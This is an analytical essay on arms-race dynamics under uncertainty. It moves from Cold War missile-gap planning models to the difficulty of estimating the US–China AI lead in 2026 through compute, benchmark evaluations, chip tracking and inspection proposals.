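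Under the percentile rule, such governments have set the loss from a surplus weapon too low. Suppose they count a loss of 1 for each surplus weapon and 19 for each weapon they are short, which makes the right percentile 19 ÷ 20, or the 95th. If each surplus weapon also provokes a reaction that does harm worth 4, the loss from a surplus weapon is actually 5, and the right percentile is 19 ÷ 24, or about the 79th.

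Jervis found an early example of this mistake in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, because the worst outcome was for Russia to build alone. He never considered that neither might build, which would have saved both countries money.

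But assuming that a rival is merely frightened can also be dangerous. Jervis notes that the British treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of their views on how the First World War had started. If the rival is an aggressor, restraint may not reduce his forces at all and may leave the state that shows it dangerously short of its own. Jervis thinks there is no easy way to say how much security a state should seek.

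He is clearer about what makes the dilemma milder. States that can survive a surprise attack can wait for better evidence before they react. Protecting missiles in silos or submarines therefore makes a shortage less harmful, which lowers the percentile a cautious planner should aim for. The same applies to the other side. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviets protected their missiles, since a less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less to fear.

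### A model of two planners

A simple model shows how much difference a rival's reaction can make. Two countries each want 200 weapons regardless of what the other does, plus 0.8 of a weapon for every weapon they think the other has. These numbers are invented. If both estimate accurately, they stop building when

force = 200 + 0.8 × force

which gives 1,000 weapons each. Now suppose each overestimates the other by 20 percent. Each then adds 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96, for every weapon the other really has, and they stop only at 200 ÷ (1 − 0.96), or 5,000 each. If they overestimate by 25 percent, each adds a full weapon for every one the other has, plus 200, and the build-up never settles.

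| Weapons wanted for each enemy weapon | Accurate estimates | Both 20% too high | Both 25% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 5,000 | never settles |
| 0.2 | 250 | 263 | 267 |

The estimate matters so much in the first row because each reaction causes another. At 0.8, one extra weapon leads the rival to build 0.8, which leads to another 0.64, and so on, until the two sides together have built five. At 0.96, the total is 25. At 0.2, the reactions become negligible almost at once, and the same 20 percent error adds only 13 weapons to each side. Jervis also argues, without numbers, that the two sides reach a stable balance if each reaction is smaller than the increase that prompted it.

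The final totals make the model look more dramatic than it is over a realistic period. Suppose both sides start with 1,000 weapons, overestimate each other by 20 percent, and adjust their forces in rounds. Each has 1,160 weapons after one round and about 1,740 after five. With a 25 percent overestimate, each has 2,000 after five. If a round takes five years, about as long as Poseidon took, 25 years would pass before anyone had much evidence of which of the two races they were in. In the 20 percent case, it would take 85 years to get halfway from 1,000 to the final total of 5,000.

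Both sides build more even if only one overestimates. If the first country overestimates by 20 percent and the second is accurate, they settle at about 1,690 and 1,550 weapons. The second country ends up with about 550 more than it would have wanted had the first estimated accurately. This case is closer to the missile gap, since the Soviets had little reason to overestimate American ICBMs.

Deliberate caution has the same effect as an overestimate. Suppose both governments have good intelligence, with a standard deviation of only 12 percent, and both plan to the 95th percentile because a shortage is 19 times as bad as a surplus. Each then plans against a force about 20 percent larger than it expects, and both arsenals grow toward 5,000 weapons. Both governments follow the rule for minimizing expected loss, but neither accounts for the other's reaction.

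The build-up is endless only if the error grows with the forces. If each side instead adds a fixed margin of 200 weapons, they settle at 2,000 each, twice as many as they would have had without the margin. In reality, budgets would also limit the build-up.

The most important number in the model is how many weapons each side wants for each enemy weapon, which depends largely on targeting. A country that intends only to destroy cities, and whose forces are hard to attack, needs few additional weapons when its rival builds more. But the planner in the earlier arithmetic who wanted two weapons to arrive on each new enemy launcher had to buy nearly 2.8 per launcher. Two countries that planned this way would never reach stable force levels, even with perfect intelligence.

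*Rivals, but No "Race"* (Wohlstetter, 1974) describes reports that American naval analysts wrote soon after Sputnik, in 1957 and 1960. The analysts calculated that retaliating against the Soviet population would take at most 1,000 megatons, while attacking Soviet strategic forces would take at least 10,000, with practically no upper limit. They warned that planning to attack Soviet forces would cause an unstable arms race by tying American requirements to those forces. Wohlstetter objected to their remedy of aiming only at civilians. He also suspected them of favoring their own service, since the Navy stood to benefit from a small missile force aimed at cities and more spending on conventional ships.

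### Did each side really follow the other?

Wohlstetter then argued that, if the theory were right, American strategic forces should have grown faster and faster, because the United States had always aimed some of its weapons at Soviet forces. Instead, he found that by the main measures American strategic budgets and forces had been shrinking since the mid-1950s. This is good evidence against an explosive race but weaker evidence against a mild reaction, because American forces might have shrunk further without the Soviet build-up.

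He also denied that a government must answer a larger threat with larger forces. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on defenses against bombers partly because it expected Soviet long-range missiles to arrive much later than they did. In the 1960s McNamara decided against a large ABM defense of cities because he expected the Soviet offensive force to keep growing. In the model, a larger expected threat may even lead a government to buy less of a weapon that the enemy can overwhelm cheaply.

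Later critics have focused on the Soviet side. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, on Soviet spending: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." They found no case in which the Soviets had reciprocated American restraint. They also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, which concluded that the Soviet build-up in numbers came mainly from a vast defense industry's need for steady production.

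Brown's remark is weaker evidence against the model than it sounds. In mid-1965 the Soviets had about 224 ICBMs. If they wanted 200 plus 0.8 for each of the 1,054 the United States was planning, their goal was about 1,040, and they had years of building ahead of them. If the United States had cut its force to 900, they would still have wanted 920. An observer would have seen the Americans cut and the Soviets build, even though the cut had lowered the Soviet goal by more than a hundred missiles.

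The model is harder to reconcile with the later Soviet buildup, which reached 1,527 ICBM launchers by October 1972. It comes close if the Soviets also counted the 656 American missiles on submarines, which raises their goal to about 1,570. But the total would be similar, about 1,510, if Soviet industry and generals wanted 1,300 missiles in any case and added only 0.2 for each American ICBM. These two versions fit the final number about equally well, but if the United States had built 400 fewer Minutemen, the Soviets would have built 320 fewer missiles in the first version and 80 fewer in the second.

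The number of launchers therefore can't settle the dispute. The 1995 study's evidence suggests a weak response in numbers, but the study also found that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology. Trachtenberg and colleagues accept that the two countries influenced each other. Their interviewees described American programs as efforts to preserve the deterrent against a massive Soviet build-up, which is a reaction, though the critics would say the Soviet Union acted first. Most of the interviewees had been officials responsible for American nuclear policy, so they had some interest in describing it as a response to Soviet policy.

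American restraint after 1965 also had causes that had little to do with the Soviets. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* attributes the slowdown to the large American lead and the cost of the Vietnam War. Soviet leaders who noticed that the United States had stopped adding launchers could reasonably have concluded that it was short of money or, correctly, that it was putting more warheads on each missile.

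The clearest American example of what McNamara called reacting to potential actions was Poseidon, which the Pentagon bought partly to counter a Soviet threat it had only imagined. Uncertainty about Soviet forces also added to domestic pressure for new weapons. The Joint Chiefs had their own reasons for wanting Nike-X, but they needed a Soviet threat to justify it, and an uncertain threat was sufficient. According to the State Department, they argued for deployment by citing the ambiguous defensive system in the northwestern Soviet Union, which analysts later judged to be weak.

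Domestic politics and the rival's forces can therefore jointly explain why a country acquires a weapon. A military service may want a weapon for its own reasons but get it only when the rival does something alarming. The Pentagon's official history of the competition, which May, Steinbruner, Wolfe and Goldberg completed in 1981, described "complex patterns of mutual influence". It rejected every sweeping generalization, including action-reaction cycles and "inexorable Soviet designs".

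Even a strong reaction would not prove that both sides were acting out of fear. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, points out that a state may arm because it hopes to gain something or fears losing something, and that its behavior can look the same in both cases. For example, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to gain leverage over West Berlin, which looks offensive, but he seems to have cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany. Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but neither can have it, because of technology, for instance, or because each demands so much. Better intelligence would not end an arms race driven by that kind of dilemma.

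### Arming that makes a country less safe

An arms race can therefore be a sensible response to a real danger. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that a state should arm if building up is the best way to protect itself in the situation it faces, even though the build-up might provoke a war. He calls a build-up suboptimal if it leaves the state less secure than another policy would have, and he thinks these are the races that make war unnecessarily likely.

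The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* calls both the American response to the missile gap and the American atomic bomb project mistaken. Scientists supported the bomb project because they feared that Germany was building a bomb, but Germany decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort. The article accepts that the scientists were right to support the project given what they knew in 1942.

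By that standard, the Gaither committee gave some good advice. Getting bombers off the ground faster and speeding up Polaris made sense if the Soviets might soon have hundreds of missiles, and would do little harm if they didn't. Both made the American force harder to destroy without adding much to its ability to destroy Soviet missiles. The committee's call for 600 ICBMs is harder to justify, because the early American missiles were themselves vulnerable to attack.

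The Minutemen that Kennedy approved after September 1961 are a better candidate for suboptimal arming, because by then the government knew that the Soviet force was small. But the purchase was suboptimal in Glaser's sense only if it made the country less safe, which depends on how many missiles the Soviets built because of it. If they built 80 for every 400 Minutemen, the United States mostly wasted money, but if they built 320, the purchase considerably increased the threat it faced.

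### When the rival's strength is hidden

Secrecy makes this worse, even when everyone is rational. In the first example, with an average requirement of 1,000 weapons, a planner who aims for the 95th percentile buys 1,329. If better intelligence halves the standard deviation to 100, he buys 1,164. He needs 165 fewer weapons to be equally confident, even though his rival has not disarmed or become friendlier. In 1969 George Rathjens, a scientist who had served on Pentagon advisory panels, called reducing uncertainty about the adversary essential to slowing the arms race.

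*General Lotto Games with Scouts* (Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf, 2024) studies how far information can replace strength. Two players commit resources to a contest, and one has some chance of learning how much the other has committed before choosing how much to commit. In a much simpler example, a country must match a rival that is equally likely to have 200 weapons or 800. Without information, it has to buy 800. If it has an even chance of finding out the number in time, it buys 650 on average, and if it always finds out, it buys 500 on average. Satellites that reliably provided this information would therefore reduce the average purchase by 300 weapons.

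The calculation assumes that the information comes before the purchase, but some of it came too late for Kennedy. It also assumes that the rival does not change its behavior because it is being watched. In the full game, the players have to allow for each other's strategies, so the side with the larger force can't assume it will win.

Governments can also mislead one another when they try to learn from what others do. Formal work published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, shows how rational states can copy each other into a costly arms race that they would have avoided if they had pooled their information. Suppose several governments decide in turn whether to arm against a common rival, and each has a secret report that is right 70 percent of the time. If the first two both get false alarms, which has a 9 percent chance, they arm. The third has a reassuring report, but it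 can see that the first two were alarmed, so it arms as well. Each later decision to arm then looks like further evidence of a threat, although it reveals nothing about the report behind it.

Something similar may have happened within the American government when the Air Force adopted the Gaither committee's figure of 600 ICBMs. Anyone who treated the committee's and the Air Force's estimates as independent would have been too confident in both.

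A weak country has a reason to keep its rival uncertain, because a rival that knows about the weakness may exploit it. Khrushchev's secrecy and boasting served this purpose for about four years. But they also made it rational for a cautious American planner to buy more weapons, as Kennedy did in the spring of 1961, while the bluff was still working.

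## How much can one state see of another's AI capability?

American analysts disproved the missile gap with photographs of launch sites, which every Soviet ICBM needed. AI has no visible part that reveals as much, since a satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show how good the models inside it are. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) called China's progress toward the most advanced models "one of the biggest unknowns in AI security". But anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models, while Americans could not do this with Soviet missiles.

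In 2026, informed people estimated the American lead over China in AI at anywhere from two to nine months. They disagreed largely because they were measuring different things.

### From chips to training compute

Outsiders often begin with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They can estimate it as

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each × share of that speed achieved × training time

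Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in one standard number format. At 40 percent of that speed, 25,000 of them perform 10²⁶ operations in 116 days. An outsider can estimate the number of chips from satellite photographs and electricity use, but mostly has to guess what speed they achieve and how long they run.

Public estimates of the compute used to train AI models can be wrong, as Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, revealed in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He thought better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute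 to recent gains.

Only Anthropic has the records to confirm this, but it had little reason to understate the figures. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, laws in California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover more models.

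Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Within a day he halved that to about 25,000, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. He had worked partly from Anthropic's profit margins, and now thought he had probably been wrong about the number format, chip efficiency and the amount of training text. He also pointed out that Anthropic had said "most", so its largest models might still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

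With cooling and other equipment, 25,000 H100s would use roughly 35 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary commercial data center. A training run of this size needs nothing as distinctive as the rail spur and launch pads of an SS-6 base.

### Why a chip is weaker evidence than a launcher

A missile launcher fired one missile at a time and had no other use, but chips that train an AI model can also answer customers' questions, run safety tests or sit idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative budget in which a company uses 66 percent of its compute to make its models more capable. If the company cut that share to 20 percent, its data centers would look the same from above.

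The capability a chip produces also changes from year to year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the published training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a chip accomplished about 44 times as much with the methods and data of 2025 as with those of 2019, and satellite images would not show the improvement in data.

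Their largest models took only 10¹⁹ operations to train, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the figures may not hold for the biggest models. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more as training compute grows. A country with few chips might therefore gain less from the same idea than a country with many.

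Uncertainty about efficiency multiplies uncertainty about hardware. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst's estimate could be off in either direction by a factor of 1.5 for the number of a rival's chips and by a factor of three for the efficiency of its methods. His highest estimate of what the rival can achieve is then about 20 times his lowest. Even if he knew the exact number of chips, the highest would still be nine times the lowest.

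A chip count is still useful. Jared Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. They also need it to run the finished model. In Stanford FSI's summer 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said that the leaders of Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage and that two of the laboratories were already struggling to meet demand. The number of chips is therefore better evidence of how widely a state can use AI than of how good its best model is.

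But even the chip count is uncertain. The podcast's host, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, mentioned reports that Chinese companies had trained models on smuggled Nvidia chips and on computers rented in places like Malaysia. Even a full count of the chips in China would miss the rented ones abroad.

### Testing the models

Governments can learn more from a model they can run themselves. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download.

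CAISI (2026) used a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and the strongest American model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

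DeepSeek's own results showed the model matching American models that were only about two months old. Both sets of results could be accurate, because the tests differed. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A test on which both models score close to 100 percent cannot show much of a gap, and developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on questions from public tests.

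CAISI's result is more convincing because CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. But CAISI has its own interests. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, a NIST announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying "American AI dominates".

The lag was shorter for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier. At finding and exploiting security flaws, it matched an American model from four months earlier. The evaluators used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Testers who do not know how to get the best from a model will underestimate it, so test scores should be read as a minimum estimate of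 its capability.

The British government's AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models by four to seven months in cyber skills. It had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

On 16 July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone, mainly because of rankings on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Kimi K3 had beaten the top American models at designing the visible parts of websites. On 23 July UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it was far behind the best American models at hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never achieved the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. These results were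 preliminary, and the overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, but they contradict the headline.

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Such a warning also advertises the model, but outsiders could check the claim once they had the weights, whereas Khrushchev's boasts about missiles went unchecked for years. NIST has since published a notice on GLM-5.3 as well.

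China cannot examine American models as closely. CAISI tested the leading American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure everything they could do. Their developers keep the weights secret, so a Chinese tester would normally have to use the public versions, which refuse some dangerous requests.

### Where the estimates of the lead come from

In March 2026 the top American model on Arena, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 39 points above the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Some accounts give the American lead as "2.7 points", but that figure is a percentage, which Fortune (2026) took from Stanford University's annual report, the 2026 AI Index.

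The percentage means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the ratings would predict the same votes, but the lead would fall to 1.6 percent. Stanford had no model to sell, so the measure is a bigger concern here than bias. Voters may not notice the difference between two models on tasks too hard for them to judge.

The estimate of two to three months comes from Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a spring 2026 essay for the Asia Society. Graylin attributes it to "recent market data" and does not name a test. It is close to the two months implied by DeepSeek's own results, though he may have got it elsewhere. He has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China and argues for narrower controls on chip exports. A small and shrinking gap helps his case because it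 suggests that the controls have not worked.

Chhabra gave the estimate of six to nine months in the podcast. He said the lead could be about 18 months if Chinese companies stopped distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers). Sasha Baker, who holds the same post at OpenAI, put the lead at about six months and thought China would have very capable models even without distillation. Both companies benefit if customers think their models are ahead. Anthropic also wants the government to act against distillation and keep its export controls, and the 18-month figure supports both requests. Neither company can see how much distillation takes place on the other's platform.

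| Estimated American lead | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 months | Graylin, spring 2026 | Best models, no test named |
| 39 points, or 2.7% | Fortune, on ratings from March 2026 | Votes for the top model of each country |
| About 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks |
| About 6 months, or 4 in cyber | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models |
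| 4–7 months | UK AISI, mid-2026 | Best open-weight model, cyber only |
| 6–9 months, or about 6 | Stanford FSI, summer 2026 | Judgments of Anthropic and OpenAI officials |

The government tests deserve the most weight because the evaluators described their methods and ran the models themselves. These tests support an American lead of about four to eight months in released models by mid-2026. The lead also varies over time, because it shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model and grows when an American company does. None of these figures covers the models that American companies released that autumn.

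A rival can also become more dangerous while staying the same number of months behind. Chhabra pointed out that a rival six to nine months behind is still a concern once models pass certain thresholds of ability.

### What outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Ten days later, Anthropic published scores for three of its models on a scale that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 and its strongest internal model scored 186.3.

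The internal model's 6.9-point lead was larger than the 4.7-point improvement from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.1 in August. This suggests it was at least two months ahead of any public model, which is a sizable share of the estimated American lead over China. The published estimates understate the American lead if Chinese companies release their best models immediately, but overstate it if a Chinese company is holding back a model that is further ahead of its public models than Anthropic's internal model is ahead of Anthropic's public ones.

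Research papers reveal a little about a state's AI capability. Graylin writes that Chinese laboratories usually publish a detailed paper with each major model, and that researchers in China write more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers. The number of papers shows how much talent a country has, but a laboratory can leave its best ideas out of them. By his account, neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about what DeepSeek had invented until the company became famous in January 2025. If he is right, even a government with legal power over a company can fail to notice what the company has achieved.

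A state may also use a model that it could not have trained itself. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, and any military with enough chips could do the same. Spies could also copy the weights of an unreleased model, leaving the originals in place. An observer can therefore be fairly sure that a state has access to at least the best open-weight model, but cannot set an upper limit on the state's capability by looking at what its own companies have built.

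Distillation is a slower and less complete way to copy a model. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. Chhabra said distillation leaves the copier behind the original, so it alone cannot explain a Chinese model that overtakes every American one.

A model does not make a military stronger until the military has approved it, connected it to other systems and trained people to use it. According to Graylin, the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work. He cites reports that it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, to plan its 2026 operations against Iran. If those reports are right, the American military was further behind American companies than Chinese companies were. He claims that Chinese agencies approve models much faster, but gives no figures.

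Military contracts and exercises are better evidence of this kind of capability than benchmark scores. A contract shows what a military wants to buy and roughly when. An exercise can show that a group of drones flew together, but an observer may not be able to tell whether software or hidden operators controlled them, or whether the system would work if an enemy jammed its signals. The military can also replace the software the following week with no visible change.

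### Tracking chips

One proposal is a registry of who owns each advanced chip, with checks on where the chips are. These checks can time how long a chip takes to answer a server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. If a chip that was supposed to be in Singapore was in Shenzhen, a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to make the round trip. If a coded reply that only that chip could produce arrived in five milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 500 kilometers of the server.

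A complete registry would show how many chips a country had and would make smuggling harder. It could not show what the chips were doing or that a Chinese company was renting some of them in Malaysia. It would also miss chips that China made for itself unless China agreed to register them. Graylin writes that Chinese companies have already trained some models on domestic chips.

American legislators proposed location checks for exported chips in 2025. The United States mainly relies on controlling sales, but smuggling shows how much those controls can miss. A registry covering both countries would need China's consent, which the United States cannot obtain through export law.

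### Inspecting data centers

Inspectors could learn what chips are doing as well as where they are. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, AI companies would log every job they ran, including the type of work, the model, the data and the hours of chip time. Auditors would check the logs, and the companies would publish how they had divided their compute. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

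That would be accurate enough to reveal a large shift in a company's priorities, but perhaps not to rule out a secret training run. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips. In the earlier calculation, 25,000 were enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in less than four months. The auditors would also miss any data center they did not know about.

Anthropic's disclosure makes this problem worse. backslashN was worried about Plan A, a proposed international agreement. It would let everyone share advances in algorithms because inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If advanced models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, more unmonitored sites are large enough to train them. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations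 to train and that newer methods were three times as efficient, so matching it would now take 10²⁶. A fixed limit on compute would permit more capable models every year.

Dean and Larsen published their plan only in November 2026, and it is meant for companies. Inspections between the United States and China seem further off. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping that month that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but that China's short record of the meeting added little detail. Inspectors would need to know at least which sites they could enter and which records they could read.

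### Sharing evaluations

Shared testing has made the most progress. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could test models before release, which would fill the largest gap in the current estimates for those two companies. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that China has begun to build a national safety benchmark. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments agreed on 26 September to set up a formal dialogue on AI. They could use it to compare test methods, but it would not give either country access to the other's unreleased models.

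They would also have to agree on what to measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies limit their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The advantage of this measure is that a company can take it before the second stage, in which the model learns by trial and error. But the figures that 机器之心 reproduces for four OpenAI models show how much the second stage can change.

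| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, but o1 and o3 were more capable, so a rival who knew only the losses would have overestimated GPT-4.5 relative to the other two.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, though it would predict ordinary text badly. Jared Kaplan objects that customers do not pay for low loss, so a company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. He prefers to add tests of the finished model's capabilities, because a company that weakened its results on those would have to either sell a worse product or lie to its auditors.

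That protection depends on the company having customers. A state that trained a model only for its armed forces would lose no sales if the model did badly on a shared test, and it could avoid the test by keeping the model's existence secret.

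## Could uncertainty about rival AI raise military requirements?

During the missile gap, a high estimate of the Soviet force led to demands for more American missiles. A high estimate of a rival's AI could raise what a country thinks it needs in at least five ways. Its government could spend more on compute, buy more drones and other autonomous systems, deploy new systems sooner, test them less, or refuse limits on AI development. Compute and drones cost money, as missiles did, but the other three responses would mainly reduce safety, and that loss would not appear in a budget.

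### From an estimate to a requirement

The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper written for the research group Forethought. If American planners wanted twice the research compute that China would have if it used every chip for research, they would need two-ninths of the American total, or 22 percent. But they may worry that China has 1.5 times as many chips as they think, or that its methods are three times as efficient.

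| What the planners assume about China | Share of American compute they need |
|---|---|
| The estimate is right | 22% |
| 1.5 times as many chips | 33% |
| Methods three times as efficient | 67% |
| Both | 100% |

In the last case, planners need every American chip, although nobody has seen any additional Chinese chips. They have combined two pessimistic assumptions, as Pentagon analysts did with the Soviet force. Even the 22 percent figure assumes that planners want only twice China's research compute. If they want the largest possible lead, they can always use more.

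The number of drones a country needs also depends partly on software. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review on deterring China, calls for more drones to compete with Chinese mass production and more munitions to close "a widening missile gap". In an invented example, a rival can launch 10,000 drones, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of stopping one. By the assurance formula that missile planners used, a defender who wants to be 90 percent sure of stopping each drone needs about 33,000 interceptors. If better software helps the drones dodge, so that each interceptor has only a 25 percent chance, the defender needs about 80,000, even though the rival has built no more drones. Analysts can look for drone factories and count their output, but the defender may have no way of knowing whether the rival has installed the software.

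An estimate of the rival's schedule affects testing most. Suppose planners expect a rival to have a new system in service in 18 months and want their own by then. They need ten months to connect it to other systems and train people, which leaves eight for testing. If a new estimate has the rival ready in 12 months, only two months remain for testing. Shortening the rival's estimated schedule by a third cuts testing time by three-quarters, and this reasoning includes no minimum for testing. The planners may not gain much by rushing, because an untested system is more likely to fail, and in the missile arithmetic, halving reliability doubles the number of weapons needed.

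A government might accept a limit on AI development if it thought it was ahead or could catch the other side cheating. If it believes the rival would cheat undetected, it will not sign, however strong or weak it estimates the rival to be now.

### The response to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems step by step. DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on training, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. A week later investors wiped about $589 billion off the value of Nvidia, the largest one-day loss in the history of the American stock market, according to Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section of their paper that gives these figures.)

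Investors apparently concluded that AI might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. A military planner could instead conclude from the same news that the United States needs more chips to keep its lead if each Chinese chip accomplishes more than expected.

President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, but it's hard to find a decision about military forces that he or anyone else changed because of it. He had announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, six days before the crash. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In May the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden administration rule that would have restricted exports of advanced chips to many countries, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". A government that had just sharply raised its estimate of China's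 AI capabilities might have been expected to guard the chips more closely, although officials could argue that selling more chips abroad would help American companies beat Chinese ones.

Congress did react to DeepSeek itself. Its annual defense law barred the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using the company's models, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. A House committee had concluded that the app passed information on American users to Chinese intelligence. This judgment about Chinese spying did change a decision, but it did not require the armed forces to buy or build anything.

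### Speed wins

A year later, on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the clearest official case for haste when he signed an AI strategy declaring that speed wins and that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. If officers took this literally, they would test AI systems less.

In their annual threat assessment, published on 18 March, the intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that it aimed to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. Hegseth had signed his strategy more than two months earlier, so this assessment cannot have prompted it, though he may have seen earlier or secret assessments. The 2030 date is also China's goal rather than the agencies' estimate of what China will have by then.

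Other decisions fit badly with a government preparing for the worst. The Cipher Brief reports that spending did not match the strategy. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the first company to put advanced models on its classified networks, because Anthropic would not waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Fear of China might explain why officials wanted the restrictions lifted, but not why they would drive away one of their best suppliers. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but the Chinese government held up the purchases because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

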